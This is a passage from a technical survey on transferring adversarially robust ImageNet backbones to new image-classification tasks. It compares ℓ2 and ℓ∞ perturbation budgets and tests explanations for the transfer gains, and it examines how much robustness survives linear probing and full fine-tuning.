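The hypothesis only makes sense for the small details that distinguish similar classes, such as the markings on a wing, because whole photographs are too far apart. Two photographs whose colour values have a root-mean-square difference of 0.1 are about 39 apart in ℓ2 distance, far more than any budget used here.

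That interpretation fits some datasets better than others. At a budget of 3, accuracy drops 11 points on Birdsnap, as expected. But the same backbone beats the standard one by two points on Aircraft, whose 100 classes are closely related aircraft variants. Accuracy drops seven points on Caltech-256, which has much broader object categories.

Similarity to ImageNet may explain these cases better, since ImageNet contains many birds and everyday objects. Terzi and colleagues explained their own results the same way.

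### Shrinking every dataset to 32 × 32

Salman and colleagues tested the hypothesis using image resolution as a rough proxy for granularity. The transfer procedure enlarges CIFAR images from 32 × 32 pixels to ImageNet size. At 256 × 256, each original pixel becomes about 64 pixels, so a change to that pixel becomes about eight times as large in the ℓ2 norm. A budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to only about 0.4 on the original.

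They shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 × 32, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. If resolution determines the best budget, every dataset should now behave like CIFAR. The table gives the gain in clean accuracy, in points, from replacing the standard ResNet-50 with the one pretrained at ε = 3:

| Dataset | Original images, linear probing | Shrunken images, linear probing | Shrunken images, full fine-tuning |
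|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2.1 | 12.7 | 2.3 |
| Birdsnap | −11.3 | 9.1 | −0.6 |
| Caltech-101 | −1.5 | 22.3 | 3.7 |
| Caltech-256 | −6.8 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Cars | −4.2 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| DTD | −8.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Flowers | −4.8 | 11.7 | −0.1 |
| Food | −6.6 | 10.0 | −0.1 |
| Pets | −8.4 | 15.5 | −0.5 |
| SUN397 | −5.4 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| **Mean** | **−5.5** | **12.2** | **1.3** |

In linear probing, an average loss of 5.5 points becomes a gain of 12.2, and the best budget is now 1 or more in 19 of the 20 combinations of dataset and architecture. The labels and the number of training images are the same as before, so the change must come from the images themselves. This is good evidence that a large part of the CIFAR advantage comes from low resolution and has little to do with the CIFAR classes.

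The shrinking result is weaker evidence for the granularity hypothesis, because shrinking images does more than remove fine differences between classes. It also makes the images blurry, unlike anything in ImageNet, and a standard backbone may perform poorly on blurry images. On Birdsnap, both backbones get worse, but the standard one drops further, from 48.4% to 13.9%, compared with 37.1% to 23.0% for the robust one.

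The full fine-tuning results favour this second explanation. When both backbones can adapt to the blurred images, the robust backbone's average gain falls to 1.3 points, and it does slightly worse than the standard backbone on four datasets. The shrunken photographs must have contained useful information that the frozen standard features did not capture.

Utrera and colleagues ran a related test on Caltech-101, retraining three blocks of the network. On images reduced to 32 × 32, the robust backbone reached 83.7% and the standard one 79.1%. When they filtered out the highest spatial frequencies, which blurs an image without reducing its number of pixels, the scores were 85.3% and 80.7%. The robust backbone led by 4.6 points both times, so removing fine detail seems to be enough to produce this lead, even without shrinking the images.

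Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy and say the question needs more work. A cleaner experiment would keep the photographs unchanged and vary only the labels, for example by training a head to separate birds from dogs and then one bird species from another. If granularity matters, the best budget should fall as the labels become finer.

### ℓ2 or ℓ∞ pretraining?

Budgets in the two norms can be compared by length. For a change δ to an image with n colour values,

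$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

For a 224 × 224 colour image, √n is about 388, so an ℓ2 change of 3 spread evenly across all values changes each by 3/388 ≈ 0.0077, or about 2/255. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, and changing each by 8/255 gives about 12.2.

An ℓ2 budget of 6.1 allows every change that an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows, and also many that concentrate on a small part of the image. It is therefore harder to defend against, even though the largest perturbations under both budgets have the same ℓ2 length. Measured by the drop in ImageNet accuracy, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is close to an ℓ2 budget of 3. A ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues reaches 63.9% at 4/255 and 62.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

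For clean accuracy on CIFAR, the norm hardly matters. Salman and colleagues also pretrained at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, all divided by 255. The standard networks score up to 2.4 points lower in their ℓ∞ results than in their ℓ2 results, so it is safer to compare gains than raw accuracies. These are the gains over the standard network, in points, at the best budget in each norm:

| | ResNet-18, ℓ2 | ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | ResNet-50, ℓ2 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ |
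|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear probing | 15.7 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-100, linear probing | 19.3 | 18.3 | 21.5 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Even with the smallest ℓ∞ budget, half a step on the 0–255 scale, the ResNet-50 gains 12.4 points on CIFAR-10 in linear probing. A change of that size to every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of 0.76. The ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1 give gains of 11.5 and 13.3 points, so converting the ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ2 length predicts the gain fairly well here.

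The ℓ∞ results also count against part of the resolution argument. Repeating each pixel 64 times increases the ℓ2 distance between two images but not the ℓ∞ distance, so larger distances can't explain why enlarged CIFAR images do so well with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

Pretraining with ℓ∞ attacks can produce gains this large, so the norm can't be why the robust source model in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* did worse than a standard one on CIFAR. That model was trained with "free" adversarial training, which reduces compute by using each gradient to update both the attack and the weights. The training method may have contributed to the worse result, but nobody seems to have tested this.

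Utrera and colleagues did find an advantage for ℓ2. With 3,200 training images and three retrained blocks, their clean accuracies were:

| Dataset | Standard | ℓ2, 3 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.5 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 51.3 |
| SVHN | 74.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| KMNIST | 81.4 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
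| MNIST | 96.4 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.1 |

The ℓ2 backbone does better on all six datasets, though only slightly on most. There is only one network for each setting and one ℓ2 budget, so the difference could easily come from the attack strength used in training rather than the norm.

The two ℓ∞ columns are more informative. The weaker budget is better on CIFAR, by 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, while the stronger one is better on SVHN by 2.8. Utrera and colleagues again point to similarity to ImageNet. In their account, CIFAR's photographs resemble ImageNet's and so benefit from detailed ImageNet features, some of which a large budget destroys. House numbers and Japanese characters depend less on such features. Resolution can't explain the difference, since all six datasets have tiny images.

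### Attacks stronger than the pretraining budget

The pretraining budget also affects robust accuracy on the new task. Hua and colleagues took a Swin transformer that had been trained on ImageNet against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, and adapted it to Stanford Dogs with adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255. They then ran AutoAttack at both strengths:

| Trained on the new task | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Share kept |
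|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 73.5 | 30.9 | 42% |
| Adapters | 68.5 | 36.3 | 53% |
| Bias terms | 67.3 | 35.9 | 53% |
| Visual prompts | 67.3 | 34.4 | 51% |
| LoRA | 63.3 | 32.4 | 51% |
| All weights | 42.5 | 20.1 | 47% |

Linear probing is the best method at 4/255 and the second worst at 8/255. Hua and colleagues conjecture that a frozen backbone gets most of its robustness from pretraining, and this backbone was never trained against attacks of 8/255. Methods that update the backbone can add robustness to stronger attacks during fine-tuning.

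The conjecture is plausible, but the drop from 73.5% to 30.9% exaggerates the effect. Every method loses about half of its robust accuracy when the attack doubles in strength. If linear probing had kept 52% of its robust accuracy, like most of the others, it would have scored about 38%. Exceeding the pretraining budget may therefore explain only about seven of the 43 points lost. Hua and colleagues did not test a backbone pretrained at 8/255, which would have checked the conjecture directly.

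A later experiment gives less support to the idea that linear probing is especially fragile. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) adapted a robust Swin transformer from the same public collection to Stanford Dogs, this time fine-tuning separately for each attack strength. Under AutoAttack, an adversarially trained linear head reached 52.8% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 26.3% at 8/255. It kept 50% of its robust accuracy at the higher strength, compared with 52% for adapters and for bias tuning, and it was not the best method at either strength.

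The 20-point gap between the two studies at 4/255 is unexplained. Zhao and Bagchi tested on a random 1,000 images and used different fine-tuning settings, but neither difference seems likely to explain the whole gap, so the exact figure of 73.5% is somewhat uncertain.

Some robustness remains when attacks exceed the pretraining budget. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) measured inherited robustness for a backbone pretrained on CIFAR-100 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, with linear heads trained only on clean images. Under PGD at one, two and three times the pretraining budget, robust accuracy was 42.2%, 18.4% and 6.6% on CIFAR-10, and 56.8%, 31.4% and 13.4% on Intel Image, a set of natural and urban scenes. Each increase in attack strength removed more than half of the remaining robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly as large a share on Intel Image.

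An attack within the pretraining budget can also greatly reduce accuracy on the new task. The same study transferred a robust ImageNet backbone to CIFAR-10 with linear probing and attacked it at only 1/255, below its pretraining budget. Clean accuracy was 92% and robust accuracy 16% when the images were enlarged to 256 × 256, compared with 86% and 57% at 128 × 128. Enlarging CIFAR images more can thus improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness.

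### Choosing a budget

If only clean accuracy matters, an ℓ2 budget of 3 is a good choice for tiny or blurred images with a frozen backbone, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 does about as well. With full fine-tuning, any ℓ2 budget from 1 to 3 is fine, and the gain will be small.

For sharp photographs, the sensible candidates are a standard backbone and robust ones with ℓ2 budgets up to about 0.5. Salman and colleagues published their backbones, so comparing several requires only the transfer runs, and the choice can be based on accuracy on held-out images from the new task. If one frozen backbone has to serve many kinds of images, a budget of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise. It gives the ResNet-50 most of the CIFAR gain with no average loss on the ten other datasets, although the ResNet-18 loses 1.4 points on those.

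Large perturbation budgets are riskier when a diagnosis depends on small details. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that robust models trained at 8/255 consistently had slightly lower clean accuracy than those trained at 4/255. This result gives no reason to start with a backbone pretrained at a large budget for medical scans, though the study did not test transfer from ImageNet.

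For robustness to attack, the backbone should be pretrained in the same norm as the expected attack and with a budget at least as large. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) follows this rule, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning on Flowers and CIFAR. The rule is inferred from the results above, and no direct comparison has established it. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers the clean ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 63.9% to 54.5%, so a budget larger than the expected attack requires sacrifices clean accuracy unnecessarily. A larger budget doesn't protect against blur or noise either, since *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) found that ImageNet models trained with larger ℓ2 budgets also tend to do worse on naturally corrupted images.

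## Why might robust features transfer better?

Nobody has settled why robust backbones are sometimes more accurate on new tasks, and Salman and colleagues call it an open problem. Of six proposed explanations, the most convincing are that robust training makes features depend less on fine image detail in one way or another. This would improve accuracy on tiny or blurred images and reduce it on sharp photographs of birds, which roughly matches the results. The other explanations either predict gains on nearly every dataset or make no clear prediction about transfer. "Accuracy" again means clean accuracy unless the text mentions an attack.

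### Removing fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that standard networks are easy to attack because they rely on patterns in the data that are real but fragile. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation δ in the attacker's allowed set Δ:

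$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature correlates with the label, but the correlation does not hold when the input is adversarially perturbed. Ordinary training rewards any correlation with the label, so the network uses both robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training penalizes the network for using non-robust ones.

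Their toy model has two classes with normally distributed features. In an example with two features, feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. B is the better predictor, classifying 97.7% of images correctly on its own, compared with 84.1% for A. But an attacker only has to change B by 0.2 to move an average image to the midpoint between the classes.

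The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. In the theory, robust training does the same but with inflated variances. For small enough ℓ2 budgets, it replaces the true covariance matrix Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ tends to fall as the budget grows. The theorem gives λ only up to constant factors, so take 1/λ = 1 as an illustration. The variance of A then rises from 1 to 2.6 and that of B from 0.01 to 1.1, which removes nearly all of B's advantage. With an ℓ2 attack budget of 0.3, the two classifiers compare like this:

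| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Robust | 0.38 | 0.18 | 86.3% | 77.7% |

To show that real datasets contain features like B, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they chose a wrong class, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm until a standard network predicted that class, and used the wrong class as the label. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when they chose the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they always gave each class the label of the next class in the list. Guessing would give 10%.

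The 43.7% result is more persuasive. Gabriel Goh found that traces of robust features could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. With the fixed relabelling, the visible features indicate the wrong class and can only lower test accuracy, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

None of this involves a second dataset. To explain transfer, ImageNet's fragile features must also be mostly useless on other datasets. Utrera and colleagues suggest this when they describe robust features as independent of the source data's idiosyncrasies, but the relabelling experiment only shows that fragile features work on new images from the same dataset.

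This mechanism also doesn't fully explain why robust features help when labels are plentiful. With enough labelled images, a linear head can give a useless feature a weight near zero, so removing such features should mainly help when labels are scarce. That fits the large gains from a few hundred images, but linear probing also gains a lot on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Either the robust network uses the freed capacity for more useful features, or the fragile features work poorly on CIFAR's enlarged, blurry images.

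### Features closer to human perception

People don't notice small perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argue that forcing a network to ignore them too pushes it towards the features people use.

Their main evidence comes from trying to match features. Write R(x) for the features that the backbone passes to the head. Starting from one image, x₁, they searched for a change that makes its features as close as possible to those of an unrelated image, x₂:

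$$\min_{\delta}\; \| R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \|_2 .$$

When an image x₁ is changed until its features nearly match those of another image x₂, the result still looks like x₁ if the features come from a standard ResNet-50, but looks like x₂ if they come from a robust one. The robust features are therefore approximately invertible, meaning that a person can recover the main content of an image from them. The inversion also worked for images from classes outside the training data and for structured random patterns. If robust features describe visible content that wasn't needed to predict the ImageNet labels, a new head has more information to use for a downstream task.

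Utrera and colleagues looked for a similar effect after transfer. They retrained three blocks of a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images and asked which training images most affected each prediction. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image had slightly more weight in training. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the influence is

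$$-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\mathrm{train}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_{\mathrm{test}}).$$

With the robust backbone, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases, compared with 55.1% for the standard backbone. At least three of the five most influential images shared the test image's label in 77.3% of cases for the robust backbone and 53.8% for the standard one. In one example, the most influential image for a blue car was another blue car with the robust backbone and a red truck with the standard one. The two networks differ by only about four points in accuracy, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain how much more often the labels matched with the robust backbone.

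The influence-function analysis on CIFAR-10 suggests, but doesn't show, that human-like features cause the better transfer. Influence functions assume that training has reached an optimum and that small changes around it behave simply, which is doubtful for deep networks. The robust backbone was also already known to transfer better to CIFAR-10. Running the same analysis on Birdsnap, where the strongly robust backbone transfers worse, would be more informative.

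Invertibility is not enough for good transfer either. Raw pixels are perfectly invertible, but a linear classifier does badly on them. Human-like features also can't be the full explanation, because strongly robust backbones do worse than standard ones on Birdsnap, even though people can tell many bird species apart by their plumage. Engstrom and colleagues note that the reconstructed images match the originals in high-level features but not exactly, so plumage may be part of what is lost.

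### Purifying the weights

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue that adversarial training mostly cleans up a small part of each feature the network would have learned anyway. They disagree with the idea that it swaps fragile features for robust ones, since in their account the network neither learns new robust features nor drops its non-robust ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a two-layer network and a simple model of images, x = Mz + ξ. The columns of M are d orthogonal building blocks, the entries of z are the amounts of each block in an image, and ξ is noise. Each image contains only a few blocks, and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z. After ordinary training, many neurons respond strongly to a single block but also contain a tiny amount of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

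The mixture of unwanted blocks in a neuron has little effect on normal images. Suppose there are 10,000 blocks and the neuron contains each unwanted block with weight β. An image of length 1 has only a few blocks, with random signs, so the mixture's response is about β. An attacker can change an image along all the blocks at once, so a change of length 0.1 produces a response of 0.1 × √10,000 × β = 10β, ten times as large. In the model, ordinary training gives nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network robust.

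Allen-Zhu and Li also measured the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 before and after ℓ2 adversarial training, and most neurons kept similar weights. However, their example of a high correlation is 0.8, which means that 36% of the new weight vector's squared length comes from a component orthogonal to the old vector. They also started adversarial training from a standard network, whereas Salman and colleagues trained their robust backbones from scratch. The theory suggests that training from scratch would prevent the mixtures from forming.

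One transfer result fits this account. In Terzi and colleagues' experiment on house numbers, the standard backbone caught up with the robust one after only a slight adjustment.

But the theory gives no reason to expect a gain in clean accuracy. Dense mixtures hardly respond to clean images, so removing them should have little effect on a new head's accuracy. They might respond more to unfamiliar images that contain many blocks at once, but the model doesn't explain why this would be true of CIFAR images and not of bird photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a related cause in its title. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. This would also explain vulnerability to attack more directly than it explains transfer.

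### Discarding information about the input

Terzi and colleagues start from the observation that people can reconstruct images from robust networks' features. This is puzzling because a common theory of learning holds that a good classifier keeps only the information it needs to predict labels, and robust networks should discard even more than standard ones, since they ignore small details.

Their analysis begins with how strongly the features react to changes in the input. For a small perturbation of length ε,

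$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1 ,$$

where z now stands for the features, treated as slightly random, and λ₁ is the sensitivity in the direction that changes them most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher information matrix.) Adversarial training keeps λ₁ small. Training with random noise of the same length only reduces the average sensitivity over all directions. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 directions, so if one of them accounts for nearly all the sensitivity, the penalty from random noise is about 150,000 times weaker.

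Utrera and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with 20-step PGD, one-step PGD or Gaussian noise, limiting perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 3, and transferred them to six datasets. Twenty-step PGD worked slightly better than one-step PGD, and both worked better than noise, which still beat standard training on all six datasets. The noise-trained network had higher ImageNet accuracy than the one-step PGD network (74.0% against 60.3%), so the ranking on new tasks follows worst-case sensitivity better than it follows ImageNet accuracy.

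To resolve the puzzle, Terzi and colleagues distinguish the information in the features from the information the classifier effectively uses. They define this effective information as what would survive small random changes to the weights, like those that training produces. Lower sensitivity reduces it. Other details may remain in the features, where an inversion procedure can find them even though the ImageNet classifier doesn't use them. A head for a new task might use these details, so Terzi and colleagues expect larger gains when the new task differs more from ImageNet classification.

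Their own results mostly follow that rule, with a large gain on house numbers and a large loss on dog photographs taken from ImageNet. CIFAR's photographs resemble ImageNet's, but CIFAR has the largest gains in Salman and colleagues' comparison, so it fits the rule only if low resolution also counts as a difference.

The two halves of the account are also in tension. If robust features barely react to a small detail, that detail will be faint for any linear head, including a new one. The information that inversion can recover may not be in a form the head can use. The loss of sensitivity explains the poor results on birds better than the remaining information explains the good results on CIFAR.

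### Learning shared structure from clearer examples

Deng and colleagues give a mathematical model in which adversarial pretraining provably improves transfer. There are T source tasks, each with two classes. An image in task t is a vector of p numbers,

$$x = y\,B a_t + \eta ,$$

where y is the label (+1 or −1), η is random noise and a_t contains r numbers specific to the task. The matrix B is the same for every task, including the new one, and places these r numbers in the much larger p-dimensional space. A good backbone is one that recovers the r directions in B. The model assumes that the source tasks cover these directions evenly and that the noise is about equally strong in all of them.

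The procedure is simple. It fits a linear classifier to each source task, finds the r directions that best summarize all of these classifiers, and then fits a small head to the new task. With n images per source task and m images for the new one, standard training has an excess loss of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{r^2 p}{nT}} .$$

The first term is the error from fitting the head, and the second is the error in the backbone. Without source tasks, the bound would be about √(p/m), which is much worse when p is large.

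If all source tasks have equally clear signals, adversarial training cannot improve on this in any important way. If a fixed share of them have much clearer signals than the rest, ℓ2 adversarial training recovers B more accurately. (A similar argument for ℓ∞ training relies on sparse signals.)

The reason is easy to see in the linear model. Let μ̂ be the average of yx over a task's images, which estimates its signal. Under an attack of size ε, the training problem for that task is

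$$\min_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\; -\langle w,\hat\mu\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_2 .$$

If μ̂ is longer than ε, the solution points along μ̂ and has length 1. If μ̂ is shorter, the solution is zero and the task contributes nothing. Standard training gives every task a classifier of length 1, however noisy.

If the noise in μ̂ has length 1, the estimated direction is about 45° off for a task with a signal of length 1, but only about 6° off for a task with a signal of length 10. An attack budget of 2 removes the less accurate estimate and keeps the other.

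This also shows how pretraining can improve the backbone while lowering accuracy on the source tasks, since the network ignores some of them. It is less clear how well this describes ImageNet, which is one task with 1,000 classes. ImageNet networks are also not linear, and no one has shown that robust training helps there by ignoring unclear classes.

Two observations count against lower backbone error as the main explanation. First, the backbone error in the model shrinks as source data grows, so the advantage of adversarial training should shrink too. But in Deng and colleagues' experiments, going from 10% of ImageNet to all of it hardly reduced the advantage on CIFAR. Second, the same backbone error enters the bound for every new task, so a better backbone should help as much on birds as on CIFAR, but it helps less on birds.

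### Shape over texture

Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, such as fur or fabric, while people rely more on shape. Utrera and colleagues propose that adversarial training shifts networks towards shape, which is more likely to be useful on a new dataset.

They tested this with Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures in ImageNet images but keeps the shapes. Without any retraining, a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 classified 20.1% of these images correctly and a standard one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on stylized images, the figures were 64.2% and 36.1%. They say in one place that they retrained only the head and in another that they retrained three blocks. They also cite the robust backbone's lead on shrunken and blurred Caltech-101 images, which have lost much of their texture.

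These tests show that robust backbones handle missing or misleading texture better, but not that this is why they transfer well to ordinary datasets. Salman and colleagues tested that explanation more directly by pretraining backbones on Stylized ImageNet instead of using adversarial training. The robust backbones were more accurate on every dataset in the comparison, which suggests that ignoring texture is not enough to explain how well they transfer.

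That is strong evidence against shape bias as a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out a smaller role. Stylized images look unlike real photographs, and training on them may damage other useful features. Such training also doesn't reproduce adversarial robustness. When Utrera and colleagues attacked networks on ImageNet with three-step PGD at ε = 3/16 (they don't state the norm), robust accuracy was 34.7% after standard training, 25.5% after training on stylized images alone and 38.5% after training on both.

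Results on individual datasets only partly support the shape explanation. A preference for shape should reduce accuracy most on DTD, which consists of textures, and strongly robust backbones do lose accuracy there in linear probing. But the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 3 loses about as much on Pets, and nearly as much on Caltech-256, whose object categories often have distinctive shapes.

### Which explanations fit the pattern?

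With a frozen backbone, robust training brings large gains on CIFAR but small gains or losses on most datasets of sharp photographs, especially at high perturbation budgets. Many explanations can account for the CIFAR gains, so the results on sharp photographs are more useful for choosing between them.

| Explanation | Large gains on CIFAR? | Small gains or losses on sharp photographs? |
|---|---|---|
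| Fewer fragile features | Yes, if those features fail on blurry images | Yes, where classes differ in small details |
| Human-like features | Yes | No, predicts gains wherever people do well |
| Purified weights | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Less information about the input | Yes, if low resolution counts as distance from ImageNet | Yes, especially for images like ImageNet's |
| Clearer shared structure | Yes | No, predicts gains everywhere |
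| Shape over texture | Yes | Partly, mainly for textures |

The three explanations that do best concern fragile features, details to which the network is highly sensitive, and textures. These probably overlap a great deal, and a small perturbation can change any of them. Robust training weakens the network's response to them, which removes useful evidence when the input is a sharp bird photograph. Enlarged CIFAR images lack fine detail to begin with, so a standard backbone that relies on it produces poor features for them.

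This also explains why shrinking the photographs turned the robust backbone's disadvantage in linear probing into an advantage, and why full fine-tuning removes most of the difference. The explanation is close to the granularity hypothesis, but it depends more on what the images look like than on how similar the classes are.

The strongly robust ResNet-50's gain on Aircraft is still hard to explain, because the classes are so alike. Perhaps an aircraft's outline matters more than its small markings, but that is a guess made after seeing the result.

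A useful control would be a backbone trained normally on blurred ImageNet photographs, which neither Salman and colleagues nor Utrera and colleagues tested. If it matched the robust backbone on CIFAR, tolerance of blur without resistance to attack would be enough to explain the gain there.

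## How much robustness survives linear probing and full fine-tuning on clean images?

Fine-tuning a robust backbone on clean images usually removes much of its resistance to attack. The loss depends on which weights change and how strong the attack is. Full fine-tuning can leave almost no robust accuracy against strong attacks, while linear probing often keeps a substantial part. When attacks are very weak, full fine-tuning also keeps a good deal, sometimes more than linear probing. Robust accuracy here is inherited from the backbone unless the fine-tuning is described as adversarial.

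### Six ways to fine-tune the same robust backbone

Hua and colleagues started from two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, with adversarial pretraining on ImageNet at 4/255 in ℓ∞. They adapted both to CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 on clean images, using full fine-tuning, linear probing and four parameter-efficient methods. Then they attacked the results with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy / robust accuracy, in per cent, and the methods run from most to fewest trained parameters:

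| Method | CIFAR-10, ViT | CIFAR-10, Swin | Caltech-256, ViT | Caltech-256, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.6 / 9.6 | 98.7 / 0.9 | 80.0 / 6.4 | 87.9 / 0.2 |
| Adapters | 97.7 / 8.2 | 98.7 / 4.3 | 85.6 / 9.7 | 87.4 / 3.9 |
| LoRA | 97.8 / 21.6 | 98.5 / 13.5 | 84.9 / 6.5 | 87.2 / 1.5 |
| Bias terms | 98.0 / 9.4 | 98.8 / 7.1 | 86.7 / 4.1 | 88.5 / 0.8 |
| Visual prompts | 97.5 / 10.2 | 98.4 / 14.6 | 85.3 / 9.0 | 86.6 / 11.5 |
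| Linear probing | 89.6 / 19.9 | 90.3 / 21.9 | 82.9 / 32.7 | 85.0 / 47.1 |

On Caltech-256, linear probing is the most robust method, by 23 points with ViT and 36 with Swin. Its clean accuracy is within four points of the best method's, and with ViT it is higher than full fine-tuning's.

On CIFAR-10, linear probing lowers clean accuracy by about eight points and has no clear lead in robustness. With Swin, it is seven points more robust than visual prompts, but with ViT it is slightly less robust than LoRA. It is still much more robust than full fine-tuning with both backbones.

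Hua and colleagues explain the Caltech-256 result by arguing that linear probing leaves the robust features unchanged, so it can't distort them. On CIFAR-10 the frozen features fit the new images less well. The idea of distortion comes from work on ordinary changes in the data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared the two methods without adversarial attacks. Full fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on test images like the training images (85.1% against 82.9%), but linear probing did better on images from a different source (66.2% against 59.3%).

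Training only a few weights is not enough to preserve the features' robustness. Bias tuning updates roughly 0.1% of a ViT-B's parameters, yet it yields lower robust accuracy on Caltech-256 than full fine-tuning does.

These tests used an attack twice as strong as the one in pretraining, so more robustness would probably survive at 4/255. However, AutoAttack would probably lower all the figures somewhat.

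### How much robustness comes from each stage?

Hua and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial fine-tuning at 8/255 and treated the increase in robust accuracy as the newly trained part. If R is robust accuracy after each kind of fine-tuning, the newly trained share is

$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{adversarial}} - R_{\mathrm{standard}}}{R_{\mathrm{adversarial}}}.$$

For linear probing with Swin on Caltech-256, robust accuracy is 54.5% after adversarial fine-tuning and 47.1% after standard fine-tuning, so the newly trained share is about 13%. Hua and colleagues report 78% for visual prompts and 99% for full fine-tuning. Their other results give these shares, in per cent:

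| Method | Caltech-256, Swin | Caltech-256, ViT | CIFAR-10, Swin | CIFAR-10, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 99.7 | 82.5 | 98.4 | 81.5 |
| Visual prompts | 78.3 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 81.2 |
| Linear probing | 13.5 | 32.1 | 41.3 | 44.5 |

Linear probing depends most on inherited robustness in all four cases, but the 13% is its most extreme result. On CIFAR-10, more than 40% of linear probing's final robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning.

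The 99% for full fine-tuning measures how much robustness a developer loses by skipping adversarial fine-tuning. Robust pretraining contributes more than the remaining 1% of the final robustness. With adversarial full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a robust Swin reaches 49.1% robust accuracy and a standard one reaches 34.8%, a difference of 14 points. Clean fine-tuning destroys robustness that adversarial fine-tuning would have kept, and the subtraction counts that robustness as a gain from adversarial fine-tuning.

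### Predicting when linear probing will do well

Because linear probing inherits so much of its robustness, Hua and colleagues expected it to do best where the frozen features already suit the new task. They tested this by comparing linear probing (LP) with full fine-tuning (FT) in two ways:

$$T_{\mathrm{acc}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{LP}} - A_{\mathrm{FT}}}{A_{\mathrm{FT}}}, \qquad T_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{R_{\mathrm{LP}} - R_{\mathrm{FT}}}{R_{\mathrm{FT}}}.$$

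Across 51 models on five datasets, clean accuracy after standard fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.896 with robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning.

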